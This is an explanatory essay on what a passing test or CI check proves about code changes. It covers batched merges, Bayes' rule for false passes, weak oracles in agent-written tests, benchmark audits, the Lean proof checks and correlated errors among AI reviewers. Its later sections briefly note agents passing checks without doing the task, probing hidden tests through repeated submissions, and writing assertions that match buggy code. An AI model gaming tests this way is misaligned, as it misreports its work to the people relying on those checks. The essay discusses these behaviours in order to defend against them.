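The upgrade broke 100 changes and repaired another 100. The pass rate would also have been 99% if the same 100 changes had failed both times, so the totals alone don't show how many of the 100 failures after the upgrade are new.

The total can even improve while an important group gets worse. Suppose the second check had gone like this instead:

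| Type of change | Changes | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | 9,000 | 90 | 45 |
| Payments | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 85 |

The overall pass rate rises from 99% to 99.15%, but the failure rate for payments quadruples from 1% to 4%. A team that watches only the overall rate would see an improvement.

When the mix of changes shifts, the failure rate can rise in every group while the overall rate falls, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose half of one month's 10,000 changes are easy, with a 0.2% failure rate, and half are hard, with a 1.8% failure rate, for a total of 100 failures. The next month, agents submit 9,000 easy changes and 1,000 hard ones. Both failure rates rise, to 0.4% and 3%, but the total falls to 66 failures. A team that gives agents a lot of small, easy tasks should expect its pass rate to rise for this reason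 alone.

A pass rate also applies only to the cases in the test suite. Claude's C compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but Regehr (2026) reports that it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 random C programs generated by one of his research group's tools and 5 of 101 generated by another. Regehr had another AI agent fix 11 bugs, after which about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more mistranslations. The original faults were therefore few and repairable, but the 99% pass rate was little indication of them.

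### Passes without a test

A change can also pass because no test in the shared run touches it. The batch below is invented.

| Change | Tests that run the edited code | Result of the shared run |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair the message queue | 40 | pass |
| B: clear old cache entries | 25 | pass |
| E: correct the export to an old file format | 0 | pass |

The run gives some evidence about A and B. For E, it shows only that the edit didn't stop the program from building or break something else. The result would be the same even if the export failed every time. An accurate table would mark E "not run", but once CI copies the batch's result to each member, E looks as well tested as A.

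Some changes pass without a run of their own. Mergify's *New "Batches Saved" merge queue statistic* (2026) counts the batches that merged this way because a later batch containing their changes had already passed. The company presents the count as savings, but it also shows how many batches depend on evidence from another run. Mergify also has an option to merge a change without any run in the queue if everything merged since the change's last update touched other scopes. This is reasonable as long as the scopes are right. If the cache and the price updates in Xia's example belonged to different scopes, the conflict between them could reach the main branch untested.

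### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that needs the fewest resources is to keep the result of every test on every change. If each of 10,000 changes a day produces 5,000 test results, and each result takes 100 bytes, the table of results grows by 5 gigabytes a day. That is less than one compressed copy of Anthropic's code. With the full table, a team can break the results down by type of change and list the tests that switched from pass to fail, even when the overall pass rate hasn't changed. Producing the results takes more resources than storing them, because CI has to keep running after the first failure.

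For each pass, CI should also record which run it came from, which changes were in that run, and which tests ran. A's cell would then read "passed with B" instead of "pass". A developer who wants to revert B could see that A has never passed without it. Bisection could skip versions that have no passing run of their own, such as the one with A but not B. Mergify's queue logs now include the scopes of each batch and the batches it was built on, which is enough to reconstruct much of this record.

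Neither record shows whether A would have passed alone. To find out, CI can retest a random share of merged changes individually, each on the version of the main branch from just before its group merged. Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes a day are faulty but hidden by their group, and CI retests 5% of all changes. That takes 500 extra runs a day and finds one hidden fault a day on average. If changes are tested in batches of eight and 2% of them fail, the original tests take about 2,700 runs a day, so the retests add nearly a fifth.

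The sample shows how common masking is, although finding one fault in 20 won't keep the main branch clean. If 500 retests find no hidden faults, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.6%. It can then decide whether its batches are too large or whether to turn off a queue setting. The sample has to be random for this estimate to work, though a team could add retests for risky areas such as payments.

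If 5% of sound changes fail by chance, the 500 retests produce about 25 false alarms for each real fault, so CI has to rerun the failures several times to filter out the false alarms. Some changes also fail when tested alone because they were written to build on earlier ones, so CI should retest them together with those earlier changes.

Testing each change alone can't reveal conflicts between changes. To find those, CI has to run the full suite on the merged code. It also helps to vary which changes share a batch, because if two changes always appear together, no set of results can separate their effects. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) formally defines this situation. Mergify's queue tends to put changes to the same part of the code in the same batch, so that a failure delays fewer unrelated changes. This probably also puts compensating changes in the same batch more often than chance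 would.

In theory, testing varied groups can find faulty changes despite compensation, with a moderate number of tests. D'yachkov and colleagues proved that a certain kind of plan that finds up to *s* + *i* defective items in ordinary pools also finds up to *s* defective items when up to *i* inhibitors are present. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2014) shows that the number of tests grows in proportion to *d* log *n* for *d* defective items among *n*, as long as inhibitors don't greatly outnumber the defective items. When they do, the number of tests the paper's method needs grows with (*r*²/*d*) log *n*, where *r* is the number of inhibitors. With ten times as many inhibitors as defective items, this expression is a hundred times *d* log *n*. Compensating changes are probably rarer than faulty ones, so most code bases would need the smaller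 number of tests.

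## How much does a pass say about one change?

A change can pass and still be faulty, even if CI tests it alone and keeps every result, because the tests may not cover its fault. The share of passing changes that are faulty depends on how well the tests catch faults and on what share of the submitted changes were faulty.

### Bayes' rule at the gate

Suppose a team submits 10,000 changes, of which 80% are sound. Sound changes pass the tests 98% of the time and faulty ones 15% of the time. Then 7,840 sound changes and 300 faulty ones pass, so 3.7% of the passing changes are faulty. If only half of the changes are sound, 4,900 sound changes and 750 faulty ones pass the same tests, so 13% of the passing changes are faulty.

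In general, if a share *s* of changes is sound, sound changes pass with probability *a* and faulty ones with probability *b*, Bayes' rule gives the faulty share of the passes:

(1 − *s*)*b* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*]

| Share of changes that are sound | Sound changes that pass | Faulty changes that pass | Faulty changes per 1,000 merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 15% | 37 |
| 50% | 98% | 15% | 133 |
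| 95% | 98% | 15% | 8 |
| 80% | 100% | 15% | 36 |
| 80% | 98% | 5% | 13 |

With no false failures, as in the fourth row, the number of faulty merges falls only from 37 to 36. Fixing flaky tests therefore saves time but makes a pass only slightly more trustworthy. Catching more of the faulty changes, as in the last row, helps far more. At 17,000 merges a day, the rates in the first row would let in about 630 faulty changes daily.

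Even a final job that accounts for every shard and every skipped test can't catch these falsely passed changes, because their rows contain only passes. Each test gave the correct result for what it checked, so running the same tests again would produce the same passes. Only a different test, or some other kind of evidence, can expose the fault.

### Tests with a weak oracle

A test's *oracle* is whatever defines the correct result, usually an assertion, which is a line that compares a value with the expected one. A test for change A, the repair to the message queue, might send a message and assert only that something arrived. It would pass even if the message arrived twice. If it asserted that exactly one message arrived, it would fail on a double delivery.

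In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) found that the oracle was weak or missing in 80.2% of 86,156 edits to test files. The edits came from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. A program searched the added lines for assertions and sorted the edits into eight categories. Weak oracles include those that check only that a value exists or that one function called another. Strong oracles compare a value with an expected one or check for the right kind of error.

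That figure makes the agents' tests look worse than they are. An edit to an existing test file may only rename something, and the file's older assertions don't appear among the added lines. Among new test files, which are a fairer measure, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects its tests. The data end in July 2025.

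The search doesn't check whether an assertion is correct, so a test that wrongly expects two deliveries still counts as having a strong oracle. Banik and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that matched what the code did instead of what it should do, so the tests passed despite the bugs. Strong oracles were also less common in edits for new features (18.2%) than in edits for bug fixes (25.6%), although existing tests are least likely to help with new features.

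### Audits of passing code

Benchmarks are fixed sets of programming tasks with tests. They usually include a reference solution for each task, so an auditor can estimate how often faulty code passes by comparing an agent's passing attempts with code known to work.

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts at tasks from five benchmarks. The attempts came from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent running GPT-5.5 split each task description into separate requirements and wrote tests for any that the attempt seemed to violate. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second agent then rejected tests that demanded something the description didn't ask for.

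The audit refuted 1,545 of the passing attempts, or 34.4%. In one task, a program had to assign values to an array in reverse order. The benchmark's tests always took the values from a separate array, so they missed an attempt that went wrong when the values came from the same array.

The refuted share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon. By Bayes' rule, this share depends on how many attempts were faulty to begin with as well as on how well the tests catch faults, so the range may not reflect large differences in test quality. The table below is calculated from the published counts, assuming that every attempt that failed the original tests was faulty and every attempt that survived the audit was sound.

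| Benchmark | Attempts | Sound attempts | Faulty attempts that passed | Passes that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 53% | 25% | 18% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 36% | 24% | 29% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 26% | 27% | 44% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 16% | 23% | 54% |

On every benchmark, about a quarter of the faulty attempts pass the tests. The faulty share of the passes varies sevenfold across benchmarks because the share of sound attempts differs so much. For the same reason, a team that starts giving its agents harder work should expect its passes to become less reliable, even if its tests are as good as before.

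The true rate may be higher than a quarter, since the audit can miss faults and some of the failed attempts may have been sound. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, and found that in 55% of them the tests rejected at least one reasonable repair.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,854 different patches that had passed, all written by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged each patch. A patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed this by giving the same output on the original code and the reference repair but a different one on the patch. By this rule, 26.1% were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, partly because the script can detect behaviour that a patch broke but not a problem that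 it only partly solved. If the confirmed verdicts are right, the share of wrong patches could be anywhere from 26% to 63%. Two of the researchers checked 15 of those verdicts, and one agreed with 10 and the other with 12.

A patch that passes the tests may still not be fit to merge. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Even after an adjustment for their strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. Some of these were faulty only in style, so the false pass rate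 was lower than half. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a person would.

### What failing tests can settle

A passing patch that nobody has reviewed may be right or wrong. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) examines when it is still possible to tell which of two repair methods is better. Nafis calculates the difference in their success rates for every possible combination of right and wrong among the unreviewed patches. The comparison is decided if the same method wins in every combination, and open otherwise.

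Take four bugs. Method A has a correct patch for the first, and B's patch fails. Both choose the same patch for the second. On the third, A's patch passes without a review and B's fails. On the fourth, A's fails and B's passes without a review. Let *a* and *b* be 1 if the unreviewed patch from that method is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference between the methods is

(1 + *a* − *b*)/4

A's lead over B can be anything from 0 to 50 percentage points, so the comparison is undecided. If a new test shows that B's patch is wrong, the range narrows to 25 to 50 points and A wins. If it shows that A's patch is wrong, the range narrows to 0 to 25 points and the comparison stays undecided.

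Without the first bug, the difference is (*a* − *b*)/3. Testing can't decide it, because a test can only show that a patch is wrong, and if both patches are wrong the methods tie. Someone has to establish that one of the patches is right. In Nafis's study, three rounds of testing took 34.7 hours of machine time and couldn't decide one comparison of this kind. Rerunning the developer's repair settled it in 0.8 hours.

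The study covered 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Java bugs. Of 16 comparisons between a trained method for choosing patches and simpler methods, 12 were decided from existing results and the other four from further evidence.

Nafis also found a way to detect false failures without running anything. Language models sometimes reproduce the developer's repair exactly, and such a copy has to pass. On the bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA produced copies, the stored results listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the models' pass rates would have put GPT-4 at a large disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its code. Teams that compare agents by pass rate could use the same check.

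### Making a pass harder to earn

The simplest way to strengthen a test is to require that it fail before the change and pass after it. If the queue test already passes on the main branch, its pass on change A is no evidence that A repaired anything. Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe an agent that writes tests of this kind for an existing change:

1. The agent reads the change and the project's existing tests, then writes new tests in separate files. Its instructions forbid it to edit the code or the existing tests.
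2. A tool copies the new tests into a second workspace and runs them on the code with the change. At least one has to pass.
3. The tool runs the same tests on the code without the change. A test succeeds only if it fails here and passed in the previous step.
4. If no test passes with the change, the expected results are probably wrong. If none fails without it, the tests are too general. The agent revises them accordingly.
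5. Once a test succeeds, the tool lists the changed lines that the successful tests have not yet run, and the agent extends them.

The agent produced at least one successful test for 62.0% of 426 real pull requests to Python projects when it used GPT-4o, and for 89.9% when it used the newer GPT-5 mini. An earlier tool, BLAST, did so for 35.4%. Generated tests matter because many changes arrive with no new tests. Haratian and colleagues cite an analysis of 160 popular repositories in 2025, in which an average of 63% of merged pull requests that changed production code did not change any test file.

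However, ADAPT treats the changed code's behaviour as correct. Suppose an agent's repair stops the queue from delivering a message twice, but now the message never arrives. A test that expects zero deliveries fails before this change and passes after it. That test protects the new behaviour from later changes, but a gate that checks whether the repair is right needs a test written from the bug report. Requiring a test to fail before the change and pass after it also makes no sense when the change should preserve behaviour, such as replacing a duplicate function.

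*Mutation testing* measures how many faults a set of tests can catch. A tool makes many copies of the code and puts one small fault, a mutation, into each. It might delete the line that marks a sender as finished, or change "less than" to "at most". It then runs the tests on every copy. If the tests fail on 34 of 40 copies, they catch 85% of the mutations, and the six they miss show the team what behaviour the tests don't check.

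The 15% that survive give only a rough estimate of *b* in the formula above, because real faults can be harder to catch than a deleted line, and some mutations don't change what the program does, so no test could catch them. The method also takes a lot of machine time. Running 40 tests on each of 40 mutated copies takes 1,600 test runs for one change, which is a good reason to mutate only the lines the change edits.

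Developers can use the same idea to train agents that write tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a training method that divides one point for each faulty variant of a program among the assertions that detect it, so an assertion earns more for detecting a variant that others miss. After this training, the agent's tests rejected 87.4% of incorrect repairs, compared with 73.0% for an agent trained only on examples, and accepted more of the correct ones. If 80% of changes are sound and 98% of those pass, the higher rejection rate would cut the share of passing changes that are faulty from 6.4% to 3.1%.

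Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task. This is harder if the agent can't see or edit some of the tests. CI can keep those tests in a protected place, add them to the code after the agent finishes, and report only whether the change passed.

Hidden tests are unfair if they depend on details the agent could not have known. This caused most of the rejections Zhang and colleagues found, such as when a test called an internal function or checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. In one case, adding a sentence to the description raised the model's successes from none to seven out of eight attempts. Hidden tests also become less useful over time, because an agent that submits often enough can use the verdicts to work out what the tests check.

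Tests written for a particular change catch more than general ones. Yao and colleagues added tests for each task before looking at any attempt, and these caught 13.4% of the faulty attempts that their full audit had found on three of the benchmarks. When they also audited up to three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, they caught 72.4%. About half of the attempts that this quicker method refuted had survived the full audit, mainly because the task descriptions were unclear, so its results would need checking before being used in a gate.

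The quicker method cost $4,037, about 15% of the cost of the full audit, which came to roughly $9 per attempt. At $9 each, auditing 17,000 merges a day would cost about $150,000 daily. Ordinary changes also have no reference solution, so a wrong test would be harder to recognise.

### Choosing among many candidates

A check that works well on a single attempt can become unreliable when a team generates many candidates and keeps one that passes, because each extra attempt is another chance for faulty code to pass.

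Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They generated at least 200 solutions per task for the short tasks in one benchmark and 50 per task in another, then ran a much larger set of tests on the solutions that passed the usual ones. Passing solutions from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing solutions were wrong.

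The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though the attempts were independent. A model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false.

In an invented example, a team has 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each attempt has an 80% chance of being right on an easy task and a 1% chance on a hard one. Correct solutions always pass, and wrong ones pass 5% of the time. The team accepts the first solution that passes for each task.

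| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a right solution | Tasks with a faulty one | Faulty share of the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 | 3.0 | 7% |
| 2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 10% |
| 10 | 53.2 | 19.7 | 27% |
| 100 | 57.8 | 42.1 | 42% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 5 correct solutions and 22 faulty ones. If a faulty solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the team should stop after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits. When a faulty solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

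*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical problems, gives the probability that a pass is false as (1 − *α*)*ε*/*ρ*. Here *α* is the chance that an attempt is right, *ε* is the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and *ρ* is the chance that an attempt passes, right or wrong. If 1% of wrong attempts pass and one attempt in 64 passes overall, about 64% of the passes are false. The paper's measurements also show more false passes on problems that took more attempts, so it would help to record the number of failed attempts alongside each pass.

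The pattern was less clear in the SWE-Gym audit. Wrong patches made up 19% to 36% of passes at every level of difficulty, including tasks that the model nearly always solved. The audit used only eight attempts per task and counted only patches that broke something, so it may have missed part of the effect.

Having several candidates can also help find the faulty ones. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an agent that looks for inputs on which passing candidates disagree. In one contest task, the programs had to find the highest possible score. Given the same list of seven numbers, one program that had passed all the tests answered 159, and another answered 167, which was wrong.

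A change to a shared code base usually has no alternatives to compare it with, but an agent that revises a change until it passes is still choosing among candidates. Revising is better than retrying at random because an error message can lead the agent to the real fault. But a pass after fifty versions is still weaker evidence that the change is correct than a pass on the first.

### A proof in 175,187 parts

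Stroebl and colleagues contrast tests with proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. An AI can make a million attempts at a proof and keep the one that the checker accepts, without loss of confidence. In the gate formula, *b* is zero, so no pass is faulty, however many attempts were bad.

The largest recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, released it on November 20, 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose core program, the *kernel*, can check every step of a proof.

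The proof has 175,187 files, or modules. A module can use theorems from others by importing them, and Lean can compile it as soon as its imports are ready. Modules that don't depend on one another can therefore compile at the same time on different processors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks that he ran on the day of the release:

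| Check | Division of the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 175,187 modules | No errors; finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | Module by module | All accepted by about 18:17 |
| nanoda, an independent checker | Whole proof, 80 threads | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, another independent checker | Whole proof, 64 threads | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
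| lean4lean, a third | Module by module | All accepted by about 21:55 |

The two checkers that were given the whole proof at once read it from a single exported file of about 62 gigabytes. Lean's own kernel can use only one thread (a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others) on such a file, and it was still running when Sutherland last updated the page that evening.

Separate results combine into a guarantee here because each theorem has an exact statement. Suppose one module proves A and another proves that B follows from A. The second module can assume A because the first module's check covers it, so if both checks pass, B is true. Exact statements prevent conflicts like the one between the price cache and the bulk update, where each change relied on something nobody had written down.

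The guarantee also requires a check with practically no false passes. If each passing module independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that all 175,187 were sound would be 0.9999¹⁷⁵¹⁸⁷, or about 1 in 40 million.

Some of Sutherland's results were neither passes nor failures. Five modules reached lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed when he raised it. Repeating a check until it passes is risky with flaky tests, but harmless here, since extra steps can't make an invalid proof valid. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, did not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", not as a rejection.

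Others repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof passed a full compile, a replay of every module and a run of nanoda on the University of Waterloo's computers. On November 25, colleagues of Alpöge posted a shorter version, with about 76,000 lines in 794 modules. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

The proof covers infinitely many cases, which no number of separate tests could do. Shortly before the proof was released, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, shared figures from a project that used Lean to verify the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸. This covered only a finite part of the problem and left everything above that height open. It took over six million modules and 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer, or about 27 years on a single processor.

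### What a proof leaves to trust

A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of this version would compile, but a true statement that differs from the intended one could have a valid proof.

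Longer statements are harder to read. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have checked all the important ones. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.

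The files must also prove that statement and not a related one. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains that volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines matched it exactly.

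The proof must also be complete. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a proof, and the code can still compile. But Lean can also list every axiom, or unproved assumption, that a theorem depends on, and any such gap appears in that list. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Unlike a lost shard, a lost module can't go unnoticed, because the final theorem wouldn't compile without it.

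The checker itself can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Such a bug could let a false proof through. Using several checkers written by different people reduces the risk, provided that they don't share the bug. Breitner also created a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The computer that runs it still has to work correctly, which is one reason to repeat the check on different machines.

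### Why most software has no such statement

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most projects. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, a small operating system kernel. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code, and the proofs had more than 20 times as many lines as the code. Langley argues that AI can now do much of this work. It matters little if an AI's proof is long and ugly, as long as the statement is right and the checker accepts the proof.

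Writing the statement is therefore becoming the harder part. For change A, a first attempt might be that every message sent to the queue reaches a receiver exactly once, regardless of the order in which senders and receivers pause and resume. Someone still has to decide what should happen if a receiver crashes halfway through a message. Change D is supposed to make the queue faster, but whether it does depends on the machine and the load. Change E corrects the export to an old file format, and the only full description of that format may be the behaviour of the programs that read it.

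Writing a program in Lean doesn't supply the missing statements. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in the language. The author defines a correct application as one that passes two test suites, one for the data it returns and one for the website. The author proved only a few properties, and everything else is as reliable as those tests.

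## Do more checkers help, or do they miss the same faults?

Most code changes come with no exact statement to prove, so teams that want more confidence usually add checkers. A second checker helps only by catching faults that the first one missed. How many it catches depends on how often the two miss the same faults.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of faulty changes, and a change merges only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two reviewers who miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the faults, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses:

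*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each miss scores 1 and each catch scores 0, the average product of the two reviewers' scores is the share of faults that both miss. That share minus *p*₁*p*₂ is the covariance, and the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations is the correlation. Solving for the share gives the formula. Here each standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so with a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 12% of faults. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the faults that the first one missed, instead of 80%.

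Since either reviewer can veto a change, false failures rise too. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes, together they reject 19% (1 − 0.9²) when these errors are independent and 14.5% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A shared blind spot can produce a correlation this high. If every AI reviewer misses the same one-ninth of faults, and each independently misses 10% of the rest, then each misses 20% overall and two reviewers both miss 12%, as before. The table shows the effect of adding more reviewers, assuming their false failures are independent.

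| Reviewers, each with a veto | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, shared blind spot | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% | 41% |

With the blind spot, the third, fourth and fifth reviewers catch almost nothing new but more than double the share of sound changes rejected.

### Twenty-seven programs and one specification

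Engineers first ran into this problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification without discussing it, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests on every program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests.

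Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may remove one-off mistakes and leave the common misconceptions behind. If that is right, the faults that survive CI are also the ones the next reviewer is most likely to miss. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

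In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, each writing the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of the programs failed together on 429 of the million tests that followed, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the programs used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

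Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority output from each possible group of three programs. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the original failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The groups that still failed did so on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that voting removed the isolated mistakes and left the one that many programs shared.

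### Errors that language models share

AI reviewers may have even more in common than students from two universities, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

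*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. These questions are often ambiguous, and Kohli notes that models' errors may be correlated differently in code review. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a set of questions with clearer answers, where the models chose the better of two responses.

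Code shows a similar pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems. Majority voting among five solutions raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five solutions came from the same model. Varying the programming language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped. The models' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept, where a team would most want a second opinion.

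In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. A pair of more accurate reviewers can still miss fewer faults. By the formula above, two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.25, will both miss 8% of faults. If each misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%.

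For the same reason, choosing reviewers from different developers may help less than teams expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using small classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between two from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

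### Weighting reviewers without an answer key

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally. A team could give better reviewers more weight, but it rarely knows which past verdicts were right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from the answers alone. Its examples are patient records, but the method also works for reviews.

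Suppose reviewers A, B and C each judge the same 100 changes. For simplicity, assume that half the changes are faulty and that each reviewer is equally accurate on sound and faulty ones. The last three columns show the estimated chance that the majority is right.

| Verdicts | Changes | At the start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 | 100% | 99% | 98% |
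| B disagrees with A and C | 21 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 21 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 13 | 100% | 68% | 38% |

1. Assume that the majority is right about every change.
2. Estimate each reviewer's accuracy on that assumption. A was in the minority 13 times, so A's accuracy is 87%. B and C were in the minority 21 times each, so theirs is 79%.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the chance that each majority is right. When A disagrees with the others, the probability of those verdicts is 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081 if the majority is right and 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038 if A is right. The majority's chance is 0.081/(0.081 + 0.038), or 68%.
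4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each change according to these chances. A's becomes 85%, and B's and C's fall to 74%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene called this procedure "slow but sure". After many rounds, the estimated accuracy settles at 90% for A and 70% for B and C. The team should now follow A even when B and C both disagree with it. The team learned this without knowing whether any single verdict was right.

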